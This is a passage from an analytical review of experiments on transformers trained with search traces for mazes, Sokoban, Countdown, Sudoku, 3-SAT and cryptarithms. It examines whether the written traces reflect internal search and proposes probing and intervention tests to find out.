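Members of the same Arizona State University group had already checked whether such traces are legal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained decoder-only transformers of about 380 million parameters on 30-by-30 mazes, using the same "create" and "close" format. A program replays each trace line by line and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as closing a cell that is not on the frontier or entering a wall. It also rejects traces that lead to a different plan from the one the model wrote.

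There were two kinds of training mazes. Those generated with Wilson's algorithm have no loops, so there is only one route between any two cells. The others follow Lehnert and colleagues' method of placing walls at random, which allows loops. For each kind, Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes and plans, but with each maze given a well-formed A* trace from a different maze.

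The table gives results on 1,000 new mazes of the kind used in training and on caves carved by a random walk, a kind no model saw in training.

| Training mazes | Traces | Correct plans, same kind (%) | Valid traces among those (%) | Correct plans, caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | – | 0.1 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
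| Random walls | correct | 56.2 | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1 | 0.0 | 95.4 |

The models trained on irrelevant traces matched or far outperformed those trained on correct ones. The result for random walls held when the team repeated the training from different starting weights (64.9 per cent with correct traces, 86.8 with swapped ones) and when they shuffled the traces differently. A correct plan here is any legal route to the goal, however long. The paper has no solution-only model for random walls, so it is unclear how much the swapped traces contribute there.

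The first errors in the traces suggest what went wrong. Across what appear to be all five kinds of test maze combined, 35.8 per cent of the traces from the Wilson model with correct traces contained malformed text, 10.2 per cent closed a cell that was not on the frontier, and 8.2 per cent were legal but did not match the plan. Only 42.6 per cent had no error. The swapped model wrote malformed text far less often (10.1 per cent). Most of its traces first failed by closing a cell that made no sense in the given maze (59.4 per cent) or running into one of its walls (30.5 per cent). One would expect these errors from a model that writes a competent search of a different maze.

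Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their checker on maze models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained, with 15 to 175 million parameters. At every size, a significant number of correct plans followed an invalid trace. They did not check the shortened Sokoban traces, but another of their experiments suggests that those may be even less valid. They trained their own models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a problem and strengthens the more successful ones. For the model trained on random walls with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid traces among correct plans fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Bootstrapping also selects responses by their plans, so Searchformer's traces may have become less faithful to A* in a similar way.

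Trace length reflects how much search a maze needs only when the maze resembles the training data. On new Wilson mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how long A* took. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. A companion study, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), tested the same model on 100 grids whose start and goal lay in open space. The model solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

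### The argument from irrelevant traces

Kambhampati's group argues that if traces helped by teaching a model to search, swapping in traces from unrelated mazes should remove the benefit, and on Wilson mazes it doesn't. They suggest that a model may only need a consistent pattern to fit. They cite an experiment in which accuracy dipped when some of the training traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were. They also cite Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer that trains on traces with parts missing. In their view, intermediate tokens may work like a learned addition to the prompt that raises the chance of a correct answer, whether or not a person can make sense of it. They allow that such tokens may sometimes be meaningful, but say a reader can't rely on it.

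The swapped models trained on traces that held no information about the maze to be solved, so they could not learn to read the route from the trace. They still found a legal route in more than 80 per cent of new mazes of the kind they had trained on. The route must therefore come from the maze description and the activations, which makes these models relevant to the question of internal search.

The irrelevant tokens can still assist. Each one adds a position whose hidden states can take up information about the real maze and work on it, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network used the positions of commas. But because the written token itself has nothing to do with the maze, it can't return a result to the bottom of the stack. Whatever the model works out before it begins the plan has to fit into the depth of the network. Set-merging of the kind that Saparov and colleagues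 found would fit. So would a stepwise computation on Wilson mazes, which are trees. Random walls do allow several routes, but the scoring accepts detours, so a good rule for getting around obstacles might go a long way. (After GRPO this reasoning is less secure, since rewards for correct plans could teach a model to put useful information into tokens that look meaningless.)

The swapped models also come close to the stricter control described earlier, a model that writes filler as long as the traces. If we compared correct traces only with no traces on Wilson mazes, we would attribute a 70-point gain to A*. The swapped traces produce that whole gain without containing a search of the right maze. Some of it may still come from information the traces share, such as the fact that neighbouring cells differ by one in a single coordinate. Traces of random tokens would remove that information too.

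### Replies to the argument

The most important reply is that the models trained on swapped traces show only that a transformer can solve these mazes without a relevant trace. Their training forces them to find a method that bypasses the text. Training on correct traces doesn't, so a model trained that way may still use what it writes. Testing this would require changing the trace while the model is running, for example by redirecting the search into another corridor, and checking whether the plan changes to match. Neither paper reports such a test.

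Some evidence also suggests that the model trained on correct traces relies on them. On new Wilson mazes, 97.7 per cent of its correct plans came with a trace in which every step was legal. One illegal step makes a long trace invalid without making it useless, so Valmeekam and colleagues set a demanding standard when they treat anything short of 100 per cent as a sign that the trace is an unreliable guide. Their case is stronger on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes within that range, and 87.9 per cent of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these figures were 16.2 and 51.8 per cent.

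Reliance on the trace would also help explain why correct traces sometimes did worse. A model that reads its route from a long trace fails when the trace is malformed, and about a third of these traces contained malformed lines. Mistakes in the trace do less harm to a model that has learned to ignore it.

Swapped traces also do not improve on plans alone in every model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It solved 99.7 per cent of Wilson mazes after training on plans alone, 100 per cent with correct traces and 98.0 per cent with swapped ones. On loop-free mazes with long corridors, the figures were 78.2, 99.3 and 76.6 per cent. Correct traces added 21 points on these harder mazes, but the irrelevant ones added nothing on either kind. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones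 because swapped traces greatly improve on the model before fine-tuning, which solved about 1 per cent, but training on plans alone improves on it just as much.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, repeated the experiment on artificial school mathematics problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent.

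| Training traces | All training lengths (%) | 15 operations (%) | 20 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| none | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces, and on long problems neither model was much better than the constant answer. The content of the traces clearly mattered in this task. But scrambled traces helped a great deal, even though none of them passed the checker. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can support the computation without being a valid derivation. They add that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

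Mazes and arithmetic may differ in how much of the work fits into a fixed number of layers. A network can explore many parts of a maze in parallel and join the results, whereas a chain of sums and products is harder to split up this way. If so, irrelevant traces should help on problems that can be solved in parallel, where the extra positions provide workspace, and should not help when each step needs the previous result. Nobody has tested this directly.

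The structure of the traces seems to matter in path-finding as well. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the route with the lowest total weight through layered graphs. Some models learned from efficient traces that work through the graph layer by layer, and others from depth-first traces that backtrack a lot and are about 75 per cent longer. With the same total number of training tokens, the models trained on the longer traces did better on new graphs, even though they had seen about a third fewer examples. Padding the efficient traces to a similar length with repeated steps did not produce the same improvement. The longer traces had more predictable next steps, which Alberghi and colleagues suggest is the likely reason. A trace can therefore be easy to learn from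 without being an efficient search, and the shortened traces that Searchformer ends up with might not be good ones to start from.

### What an examination of the activations could test

Neither Lehnert and colleagues nor Valmeekam and colleagues analysed their models' activations, and no one else appears to have published such an analysis. The studies of maze-solving transformers mentioned earlier found maps inside the networks, but those networks were not trained on A* traces.

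Searchformer before bootstrapping can serve as a matched control for the model later trained on shortened traces. One could stop both models where several frontier states tie for the lowest sum of path cost and heuristic, and probe the hidden activations for which of the tied states lie on an optimal route. If the probe can read this only in the model trained on shortened traces, the next step would be to change that information and see whether the model examines a different state. To distinguish look-ahead from a learned cue, the tied states would have to look alike for several moves and differ only after that.

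The swapped models allow an even cleaner test because the frontier they have learned to track belongs to the imaginary maze in the trace. If a probe also found a frontier for the real maze, copying the trace could not explain it. After having the model write the same irrelevant trace for two different mazes, an experimenter could then copy the hidden states at the trace positions from one run into the other. If the plan switches to the other maze's route, those positions held information about the real maze that the model was using.

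## Dualformer: answering with the trace dropped

Searchformer writes a trace before every plan, so its results can't show what a trace-trained network does without one. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a model that can answer with or without a trace. All five researchers had worked on Searchformer, and they kept its puzzles, token format and encoder-decoder architecture. When Dualformer writes only the plan, it finds an optimal route for 80.0 per cent of new 30-by-30 mazes, compared with 30.0 per cent for a solution-only model of the same size. Training on traces clearly affects how the network performs even when it writes none, but it is much less clear whether the network is searching internally.

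### Four levels of dropping

Su and colleagues call their method structured trace dropping. Each time a training example comes up, the program randomly picks one of five versions of it. The table shows which parts of the nine-line trace for the three-by-three maze each version keeps.

| Level | What the program removes | What is left in the small maze | Trace tokens | Share of maze training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
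| 0 | nothing | all nine lines | 45 | 45% |
| 1 | every "close" line | five "create" lines with costs | 25 | 16.7% |
| 2 | the costs as well | five "create" lines without costs | 15 | 16.7% |
| 3 | a random 30% of the "create" lines as well | three or four of those lines | about 10 | 16.7% |
| 4 | the whole trace | only the plan | 0 | 5% |

For Sokoban the probabilities are 70, 5, 10, 10 and 5 per cent. The team tried three sets of probabilities and kept the one with the lowest validation error for each kind of puzzle.

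A* chooses the next cell by comparing sums of costs, but Level 2 traces omit both the sums and the choice. The next "create" line still has to name a neighbour of the chosen cell, so even at this level, a model that continues the trace correctly must make that comparison, or approximate it, in its activations. Su and colleagues did not check whether the model's traces are legal.

The first word of the response sets the mode. If the experimenter starts the response with "plan", the model writes the plan straight away (fast mode). If the experimenter starts it with "create", the model writes a trace first (slow mode). The model can also generate the first word itself.

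The maze model has 15 million parameters. It trained on the same schedule as the earlier maze models, so each of its 100,000 mazes appeared about 64 times. On average, each maze appeared 29 times with the full trace, 32 times with a reduced trace and only three times with the plan alone. If the solution-only model followed the same schedule, it trained on each plan alone about 64 times and still did far worse.

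### Results with and without a trace

Su and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 new puzzles of each kind and sampled 64 responses per puzzle. The middle columns give the percentage of puzzles for which at least one response contained an optimal plan.

| Puzzle | Solution-only | Dualformer, fast | Dualformer, slow | Distinct correct plans: solution-only | Distinct correct plans: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
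| Maze 15×15 | 72.0 | 91.8 | 99.6 | 1.52 | 9.05 |
| Maze 20×20 | 56.3 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 1.52 | 17.27 |
| Maze 25×25 | 39.7 | 83.9 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 21.23 |
| Maze 30×30 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 97.6 | 1.86 | 18.23 |
| Sokoban | 86.8 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 1.24 | 4.92 |

Dualformer still performs better on mazes when it writes out the trace. Slow mode leads fast mode by 8 points on the smallest mazes and by 18 on the largest.

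Some entries in the paper can't be right. It reports that fast mode on Sokoban solves 97.3 per cent of puzzles optimally but only 94.8 per cent at all, although every optimal plan is also a solution. The two numbers may have been swapped, and correcting them would shrink fast mode's odd lead over slow mode from 2.8 points to 0.3. The same problem appears for slow mode on 25-by-25 mazes, where the paper gives 99.9 per cent optimal and 99.7 per cent solved. Errors of this size are too small to explain a 50-point gap, but they are a reason to ignore differences of two or three points.

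### Sixty-four chances per maze

A score that counts the best of 64 responses favours a model that varies its answers. Suppose one model always repeats the same plan and gets 30 per cent of mazes right, so it scores 30 per cent. Suppose another has a 5 per cent chance of writing an optimal plan on each attempt, independently and for every maze. It is one-sixth as likely to succeed on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 per cent. If the test required at least three optimal plans out of 64, the second model would still score 63 per cent. On that stricter test, Dualformer scores 66.0 per cent on 30-by-30 mazes, compared with 26.0 for the solution-only model.

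The paper also reports a quality score called SWC (success weighted by cost), and defines it for one puzzle as

$$\text{SWC} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{L_{\min}}{L_i}$$

Here C is the set of responses that contain a correct plan, Lᵢ is the number of steps in response i's plan, and L_min is the number in the shortest possible plan. This would be a fairer comparison because it averages over all responses and extra variety doesn't raise the score. On 30-by-30 mazes, Dualformer scores 0.906 in fast mode and the solution-only model scores 0.50.

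However, this formula can't have produced these scores. Dualformer wrote three or more correct plans for only 85.7 per cent of the mazes, and each remaining maze can add at most 2/64 to the sum, so the average can't exceed 0.86. The solution-only model's 0.50 is also above its ceiling of 0.48. Both scores fit Lehnert and colleagues' definition, which takes the best of the 64 plans for each puzzle. If the team used that definition, SWC gives partial credit for detours but rewards variety just as the main score does.

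The tables therefore don't show which model is better on a single attempt. Dualformer averages 18.23 distinct correct plans in 64 responses, so between 28 and 86 per cent of its responses are correct. For the solution-only model, the figure is at most 48 per cent. I expect Dualformer is ahead, but the size of its lead is unknown.

Su and colleagues report accuracy on single answers for language models that they fine-tuned on school mathematics with individual reasoning steps randomly dropped. When the models answered without writing out steps, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent to between 11.0 and 11.8, and Llama-3-8B's from 13.1 to between 13.3 and 13.8. These gains are small, and the dropped steps were derivations that involved no search.

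### What the traces may have taught

A lack of variety in a model's answers can also be a sign of memorization. A model that has seen the same plan for the same maze 64 times may memorize it and become overconfident, and then keep sampling nearly the same answer on new mazes. Su and colleagues suspect this happened to the solution-only model, while Dualformer learned the structure of the maze.

Their ablation supports the first half of this. They trained models on a mixture of full traces and bare plans, without any of the partial dropping, and varied the share of bare plans. These are the results in fast mode:

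| Share of bare plans | 30×30, optimal (%) | 30×30, distinct correct plans | Sokoban, optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3 | 11.85 | 84.0 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 19.35 | 94.0 |
| 20% | 55.4 | 9.97 | 94.0 |
| 40% | 43.4 | 3.79 | 96.0 |
| 60% | 39.2 | 3.09 | 98.0 |
| 80% | 38.0 | 2.75 | – |
| 100% (solution-only) | 30.0 | 1.86 | 86.8 |

The mixture with 10 per cent bare plans comes within about three points of Dualformer, so removing the trace in stages is not essential to fast mode. Partial traces still help when the share of bare plans is held at 5 per cent, where they add 14 points. Raising the share above 10 per cent makes the maze model's answers less accurate and less varied, even though the test asks for bare plans. This pattern is consistent with memorization.

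The same mixtures also do badly in slow mode. With 60 per cent bare plans, the model finds an optimal plan for 43.0 per cent of 30-by-30 mazes after writing a trace and for 39.2 per cent without one. The trace hardly helps, perhaps because the model has learned to produce the plan directly from the maze and does so even after writing a trace. Alternatively, overfitting may have spoiled the traces as well as the plans. Checking the traces for errors could distinguish the two explanations.

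Sokoban doesn't follow this pattern. Accuracy there rises with the share of bare plans up to 60 per cent, and the 60 per cent mixture scores slightly above Dualformer. This contradicts the paper's claim that Dualformer beats every mixture on every task.

If plan-only training falls short because it teaches the network too little per maze, a richer training task should help even without traces. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) tested such a task in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*. They hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained the network to fill them in from the rest. The network had to predict many steps ahead and backwards, and the hidden tokens varied each time it saw the same plan. With 8 million parameters and 100,000 of Lehnert and colleagues' mazes, it reproduced the reference plan for 85.5 per cent of new 30-by-30 mazes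 on a single attempt. Ordinary training on plans had reached 13.3 per cent with 15 million parameters, and training on A* traces had reached 70.2 per cent with 175 million.

The new network was also deeper (20 layers each in the encoder and decoder, against six in the 15-million-parameter model) and trained for up to 3,000 passes over the data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task. But Nolte and colleagues also compared the two training tasks on loop-free mazes, with the same number of parameters and mazes, and found 93.8 per cent against 18.8. A transformer can evidently learn to plan paths through large mazes without seeing any dead ends written out. A large gain in fast mode is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to carry out the traces' search internally.

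Training on traces may also improve the network's representation of the maze. A plan only tests how well the network represents the walls along one route, whereas a trace tests this all over the maze, because each "create" line depends on whether a particular cell is open. Dualformer's encoder reads the maze before the decoder receives the word that sets the mode, so it produces the same representation in both modes. What it learned about walls from the traces is therefore available when the decoder writes only the plan. A better representation would help whether the network searches or follows local cues.

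### How much search could fit

The model trained on complete traces writes an average of 1,538 tokens for a 30-by-30 maze. At five tokens per line, that is about 300 operations. A* has to create a cell before examining and closing it, so at most about 150 of these operations examine a cell.

In fast mode, Dualformer has six decoder layers and writes three tokens for each cell of the plan. The dataset includes only mazes whose best plan has at least as many steps as the maze is wide, which is 30 here. Writing 30 cells takes 90 passes, or 540 layers of computation, so there seems to be room for 300 operations.

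Most of this computation comes too late to help choose the first move. The first cell of the plan is the start, which the model copies from the maze description, so the tokens written so far contain nothing new. The model therefore has only six encoder layers followed by six decoder layers in which to choose its first move. Twelve layers can't perform 150 examinations one after another. If the network searches before it chooses a corridor, it must follow many branches at once, and it can't be running A* in anything like its written form.

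The network has enough layers for a parallel search like the set-merging that Saparov and colleagues found, which reaches 32 steps in six layers. But that method needs a token position for every vertex, and the maze description lists only the walls, so the 450 to 630 open cells have no positions of their own. The network would have to store information about these cells at the positions of nearby walls, and Saparov and colleagues' small networks had trouble learning even on far smaller graphs. I find a complete search less plausible than a search of a few moves around each fork, with learned cues for the rest. Such a limited search would also fit the widening gap between fast and slow mode on larger mazes.

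In one of the paper's examples, a 15-by-15 maze, the start is at column 9, row 10, and the goal is at column 3, row 6. Dualformer's fast-mode route takes 16 moves. It runs along row 10 past three openings into a dead-end pocket of four cells, continues beyond the goal's column to the edge of the maze, and comes back to the goal from the other side. In slow mode, Dualformer writes 47 "create" lines and then the same plan. Two of the pocket's cells are only three moves from the goal if one ignores the walls, so the rule "move to any open cell nearer the goal" would have led into the pocket. The network did better than that rule, but not necessarily by much, because looking three moves ahead is enough to see that the pocket is closed. This is also a single maze, which the paper uses to illustrate the output format.

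### Too few walls

Su and colleagues also tested a Dualformer trained on 20-by-20 mazes, in which walls filled 30 to 50 per cent of the cells, on mazes with other wall densities. They report only slow mode. At the training densities, it found an optimal plan for 97 to 100 per cent of the mazes. With 60 per cent walls, this fell to 68 per cent. With 10 or 20 per cent walls, it didn't find any correct plan at all. (The paper states that each test used 50 mazes, which can't produce a figure of 97 per cent.)

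Simply moving nearer to the goal would solve many nearly empty mazes, and so would any working search. The model's failure on them therefore shows that it has learned a procedure that depends on how its training mazes looked. Su and colleagues suspect that the shorter maze description is the problem. But the model did well on most rectangular mazes, including all those of 20 by 10 cells. If these had the usual wall density, they had 60 to 100 walls, similar to the 80 or so in a 20-by-20 maze with 20 per cent walls, so length alone can't explain the failure. The large open areas seem a more likely cause. This is evidence against a general search in slow mode, but only weak evidence about fast mode, where the model doesn't have to keep a long trace in order.

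### Tests that would decide

No one appears to have published an interpretability study of Dualformer. Some easier experiments could be done first. Scoring one response per maze would remove the advantage of variety, and stopping the solution-only model's training early would show how much of its weakness comes from memorization. The most informative experiment would be to train Dualformer on traces from the wrong mazes, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with models that always write a trace. If fast mode improved just as much, the searches in the traces could not be the reason.

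To test whether the network compares routes, one could build pairs of mazes with a fork near the start. In both mazes, the right-hand corridor is the shortest route to the goal. The left-hand corridor is a dead end in one maze and a longer route to the goal in the other. Because the best plan is the same in both, a probe that distinguishes the mazes can't be doing so by decoding the plan. The blockage should be several moves from the fork and in a different place in each pair, so that the probe can't identify the dead end from any single wall.

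Probing should start at the word "plan" that opens the response. In a different maze-solving transformer, Ivanitskiy and colleagues could read the map at the corresponding token from the second layer on, so the later layers could have used it. Running the same probes on the solution-only model, and on the model trained on the mixture with 10 per cent bare plans, would show whether the traces made the difference.

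If the probe succeeds, the experimenter should swap the network's representations of the two corridors, so that the dead end is represented as leading to the goal, and leave its representation of the walls unchanged. A network that searches should then enter the dead end, while one that relies on cues near the fork should still turn right. Such edits can work even when they produce unusual activations. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), summarizing the sparse-autoencoder study of maze transformers, reports that those networks could reason with more active features than occurred in training.

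## Countdown, Sudoku and other puzzles: training on backtracking

Several groups have trained transformers to write out searches with backtracking for number puzzles. Unlike a maze, a number puzzle doesn't come with its states laid out, so a written trace has to record more. Like Searchformer, these models still write a trace when they answer, but studying them can show how much of the search the network does internally as it writes. The network may have learned the whole search, or only a rule for producing the next line from the lines already written, like the one Ma and Sojoudi constructed.

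### A dead end in Countdown

In Countdown, a player must reach a target by combining given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of combining them. In the four-number version, the player must use each number exactly once, and here all results must be positive whole numbers. A game lasts three moves, and there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 ways to choose them, including some with illegal divisions.

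Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 9 and the target is 34. Part of a depth-first search could look like this:

| Step | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| 5 × 8 = 40 | 2, 9, 40 |
| 40 − 9 = 31 | 2, 31 |
| 31 + 2 = 33 | 33 (not the target) |
| … all other ways to finish from 2, 9, 40 … | |
| return to the start | 2, 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 − 5 = 4 | 2, 4, 8 |
| 4 × 8 = 32 | 2, 32 |
| 32 + 2 = 34 | 34 (target) |

There are 31 legal ways to finish from 2, 9 and 40, but none reaches the target of 34, and the closest result is 33. To avoid this branch without writing anything, a network would have to determine from the three numbers alone that 34 is out of reach.

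Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a transformer with 250 million parameters on 500,000 written Countdown searches. The searches came from twelve strategies, some depth-first and some breadth-first (examining all states at one depth before going deeper), and only about 57 per cent reached the target. The text records the current numbers, the target, the chosen moves, the returns to earlier states and the checks against the target. It omits the estimates that the strategies use to rank moves, because Gandhi and colleagues expected a model to form its own internal version of whatever the trace leaves implicit.

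One of the estimates is the difference between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. It ranks 2, 9, 40 (sum 51, off by 17) ahead of 2, 4, 8 (sum 14, off by 20), so a search guided by it enters the dead end before trying the right move. To continue such a trace correctly, a network has to compare moves in its activations, but it doesn't need to look more than one move ahead.

The model trained on search traces solved 51.27 per cent of puzzles with new sets of numbers. A model of the same architecture, trained for the same number of steps on optimal solutions only, solved 25.73 per cent, even though its data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the search data only 285,000. The states the search model visited overlapped most with those of depth-first search using the sum estimate, but the overlap was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model did not copy any single strategy. After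 further training that rewarded correct answers, Gandhi and colleagues' models also solved 36 per cent of the previously unsolved problems, including some that no strategy in the training data had solved.

### One long search or many short attempts

A trace of up to 4,096 tokens can contain many attempts, and Gandhi and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the correct path appears anywhere in it. The model trained on optimal solutions makes only one attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison, with total computation held equal. They trained one model on depth-first traces and a direct model on only the solution paths from those traces. At test time, the direct model wrote several independent solutions, and a program checked whether any was correct.

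On Countdown, the direct model outperformed the backtracking model at every budget. On hard Sudoku puzzles, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the backtracking model did better. The quality of the traces may explain part of the difference, since depth-first search solved 57 per cent of the Countdown puzzles in the training data and 98 per cent of the Sudokus. The length of the solutions probably matters too. A Countdown solution has three moves, so starting again takes little work, whereas one wrong digit can spoil a Sudoku solution of some 60 cells.

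Qin and colleagues also counted the mistakes each Countdown model made before it found a solution. The backtracking model's count rose and fell with that of the depth-first search it had learned from. The direct model solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts. Many puzzles have more than one solution, but ten random sequences would cover less than 1 per cent of the 1,152 possible ones, so the direct model's moves must reflect a good deal of information about where they lead. That information could come from a short internal search or from learned cues such as "if the target is just above a multiple of 8, try to make that multiple". The program that checked the finished candidates, which was outside the network, decided between them.

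Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the backtracking model at all budgets, apparently by letting it depart from the strategy in its training data. It also made the direct model better at single attempts, but that model then benefited less from making many.

### How little a next-line rule needs

A model can backtrack efficiently without representing any branch it is not on. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this for a model that picks its next step from its current step alone, with no memory or information about the target. It moves through a graph with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of nodes, and L parallel edges join the two nodes of a pair. Shortest paths contain no return journeys, so a model trained on them does not learn how to come back from a dead end. At each pair on the way back, it has no preference between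 the L edges towards the dead end and the one edge towards the fork, and the time it needs grows in proportion to W·L^K. When the same model is trained with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, it learns to go straight back, and the time grows only in proportion to W·K. A fresh model trained on the rewarded model's traces also learns to do this, so its traces show a search with prompt returns from dead ends even though the model does not compare branches.

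Transformers have far more capacity than this toy model, but they can match a search algorithm's results without reproducing its decisions. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, trained transformers on traces of several algorithms that search a hidden tree. The models matched the algorithms on measures such as how often and how quickly they found the best reward. For algorithms that pick directly from the list of unvisited nodes, the models' probabilities for the next node were also close to the algorithms' own. The probabilities diverged much more for algorithms that choose each node by walking down from the root. The traces named only the chosen node, so the network had to do the walk in its activations. Kim and colleagues attribute the divergence partly to this and partly to the randomness of some of the algorithms.

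### Same state, different past

In a sound search, the decision to backtrack depends only on the current state, since two searches that reach the same state have the same options left. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers learn this from search traces. Its main task is 3-SAT, which involves assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause contains three variables, some of them negated, and holds if at least one of the three has the value the clause requires.

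The transformer, which has about 6 million parameters, picks the next variable and value and decides whether to go on or backtrack. An ordinary program works out which other values follow and flags any clause that has become false. Each step of the trace contains the complete current state, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from earlier steps. After training the model on 5,000 such traces, Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. The model chose the same action in only 71.4 per cent of them.

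They fix this with an attention mask that stops each step from attending to earlier steps but leaves the problem description and the current step visible. They also restart the position numbers at each step. Together these changes prevent the history from influencing the output, and agreement rises to 100 per cent. The table shows how many of 200 solvable formulas with 50 variables each model solved, first with the growing trace as input and then with the earlier steps deleted.

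| Model | With full trace (%) | Earlier steps deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 16.5 ± 11.2 | 4.8 ± 1.2 |
| Masked attention | 28.9 ± 1.9 | 93.4 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 single states | – | 93.0 ± 2.0 |
| Small non-transformer network given the state's features | – | 99.2 ± 0.8 |

The last two rows show that the state contains everything the decision needs and that a transformer can learn to use it. Training on whole traces led the ordinary model to a rule that depends on the path instead. (The masked model does worse with the full trace because, according to Phua and colleagues, long traces push the current step to positions beyond those it saw in training.)

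Deleting the history may exaggerate how much the ordinary model depends on it. In training, only the first state of a search came directly after the problem, so a state from deep in the search is unfamiliar there. The test with paired histories is more reliable in this respect. Its actions include the choice of the next variable, for which several answers can be equally good, but Phua and colleagues tested the decision to continue or backtrack separately and found that it also depended on the history.

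Even the masked model reacts only to contradictions the program has already exposed. Recognizing a state that cannot lead to a solution but is not yet contradictory, like 2, 9, 40 in the Countdown example, requires look-ahead. Phua and colleagues tried adding a learned check for such states, but it did not help.

### Is this branch dead?

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for this judgment in a network's activations. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on Countdown puzzles with six numbers, not all of which must be used, and targets from 100 to 999. A modified A* search produced the training traces, which mark each backtrack with the word "BACK". The model gives a correct final expression for 71 per cent of new puzzles.

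Nwadike and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from many points in the trace to predict whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final answer would be correct. The probes for the final answer did better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The researchers report that probes can predict reachability too, but give no score for it.

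Next they tried to steer the model towards correct reasoning by adding the directions they had found to its activations. On 256 puzzles, the best settings for steering attention heads corrected five answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 heads with the probe directions corrected three answers and made seven wrong. Changing the layer, position, strength or method of finding the direction did not produce a consistent gain.

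One possible explanation for these results is that the network doesn't use the information the probes found, and it is only a by-product. An early probe for the final answer, for example, could be picking up how hard the puzzle is. Another is that the network uses the information in a way this test misses. If a network has a signal for "this branch is dead", a stronger signal should make it turn back sooner, but not necessarily solve more puzzles. Nwadike and colleagues did find that steering changed how often the model wrote "BACK", but the changes followed no common pattern.

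Their example of a dead end is also wrong. They say 425 cannot be reached from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) equals 425. They describe their reachability labels as exact, so the error may be only in the text. If the labels contain similar errors, the reachability probe is harder to interpret.

### Verdicts that don't follow

A written verdict can also fail to match the evidence next to it. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026), an independent researcher, tried to teach language models to solve cryptarithms, equations in which symbols stand for digits. In Patel's version, the symbols also hide the operations. No single column is enough to determine a digit, so a solver has to try assignments until all the example equations hold at once. Patel's search program answers about 71 per cent of the puzzles. A language model with 30 billion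 parameters, fine-tuned on written versions of the search, answered between 1 and 7 per cent across eleven trace designs. Reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes didn't help either.

Patel then checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's responses. In the most common kind of line, which tests a candidate and keeps or drops it, the arithmetic was correct in all 390 cases, but the conclusion followed from it in only 34.9 per cent. In one line, the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded that nothing matched. Patel attributes this to training, where the model always sees "drop" in a context where dropping is correct, and so learns it as a stock phrase. The maze models trained on A* traces from the wrong maze also wrote searches that did not fit the problem, but they still found a route, whereas the cryptarithm models had no other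 way to reach the answer.

Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, scored between 1 and 4 per cent after training on the same data. Two much larger models, given only the examples in the prompt, scored 5 and 0 per cent on 20 puzzles. The second ran out of its 7,680 tokens on every puzzle.

Patel revealed the meaning of the symbols to test whether the search itself was the obstacle. Accuracy on 42 puzzles rose from 3 to 57 per cent with the full key, but only to 5 per cent with half of it. The key also shortens the work, so the experiment doesn't fully separate searching from handling a long derivation. If length were the obstacle, though, one might expect half the key to help more than it did.

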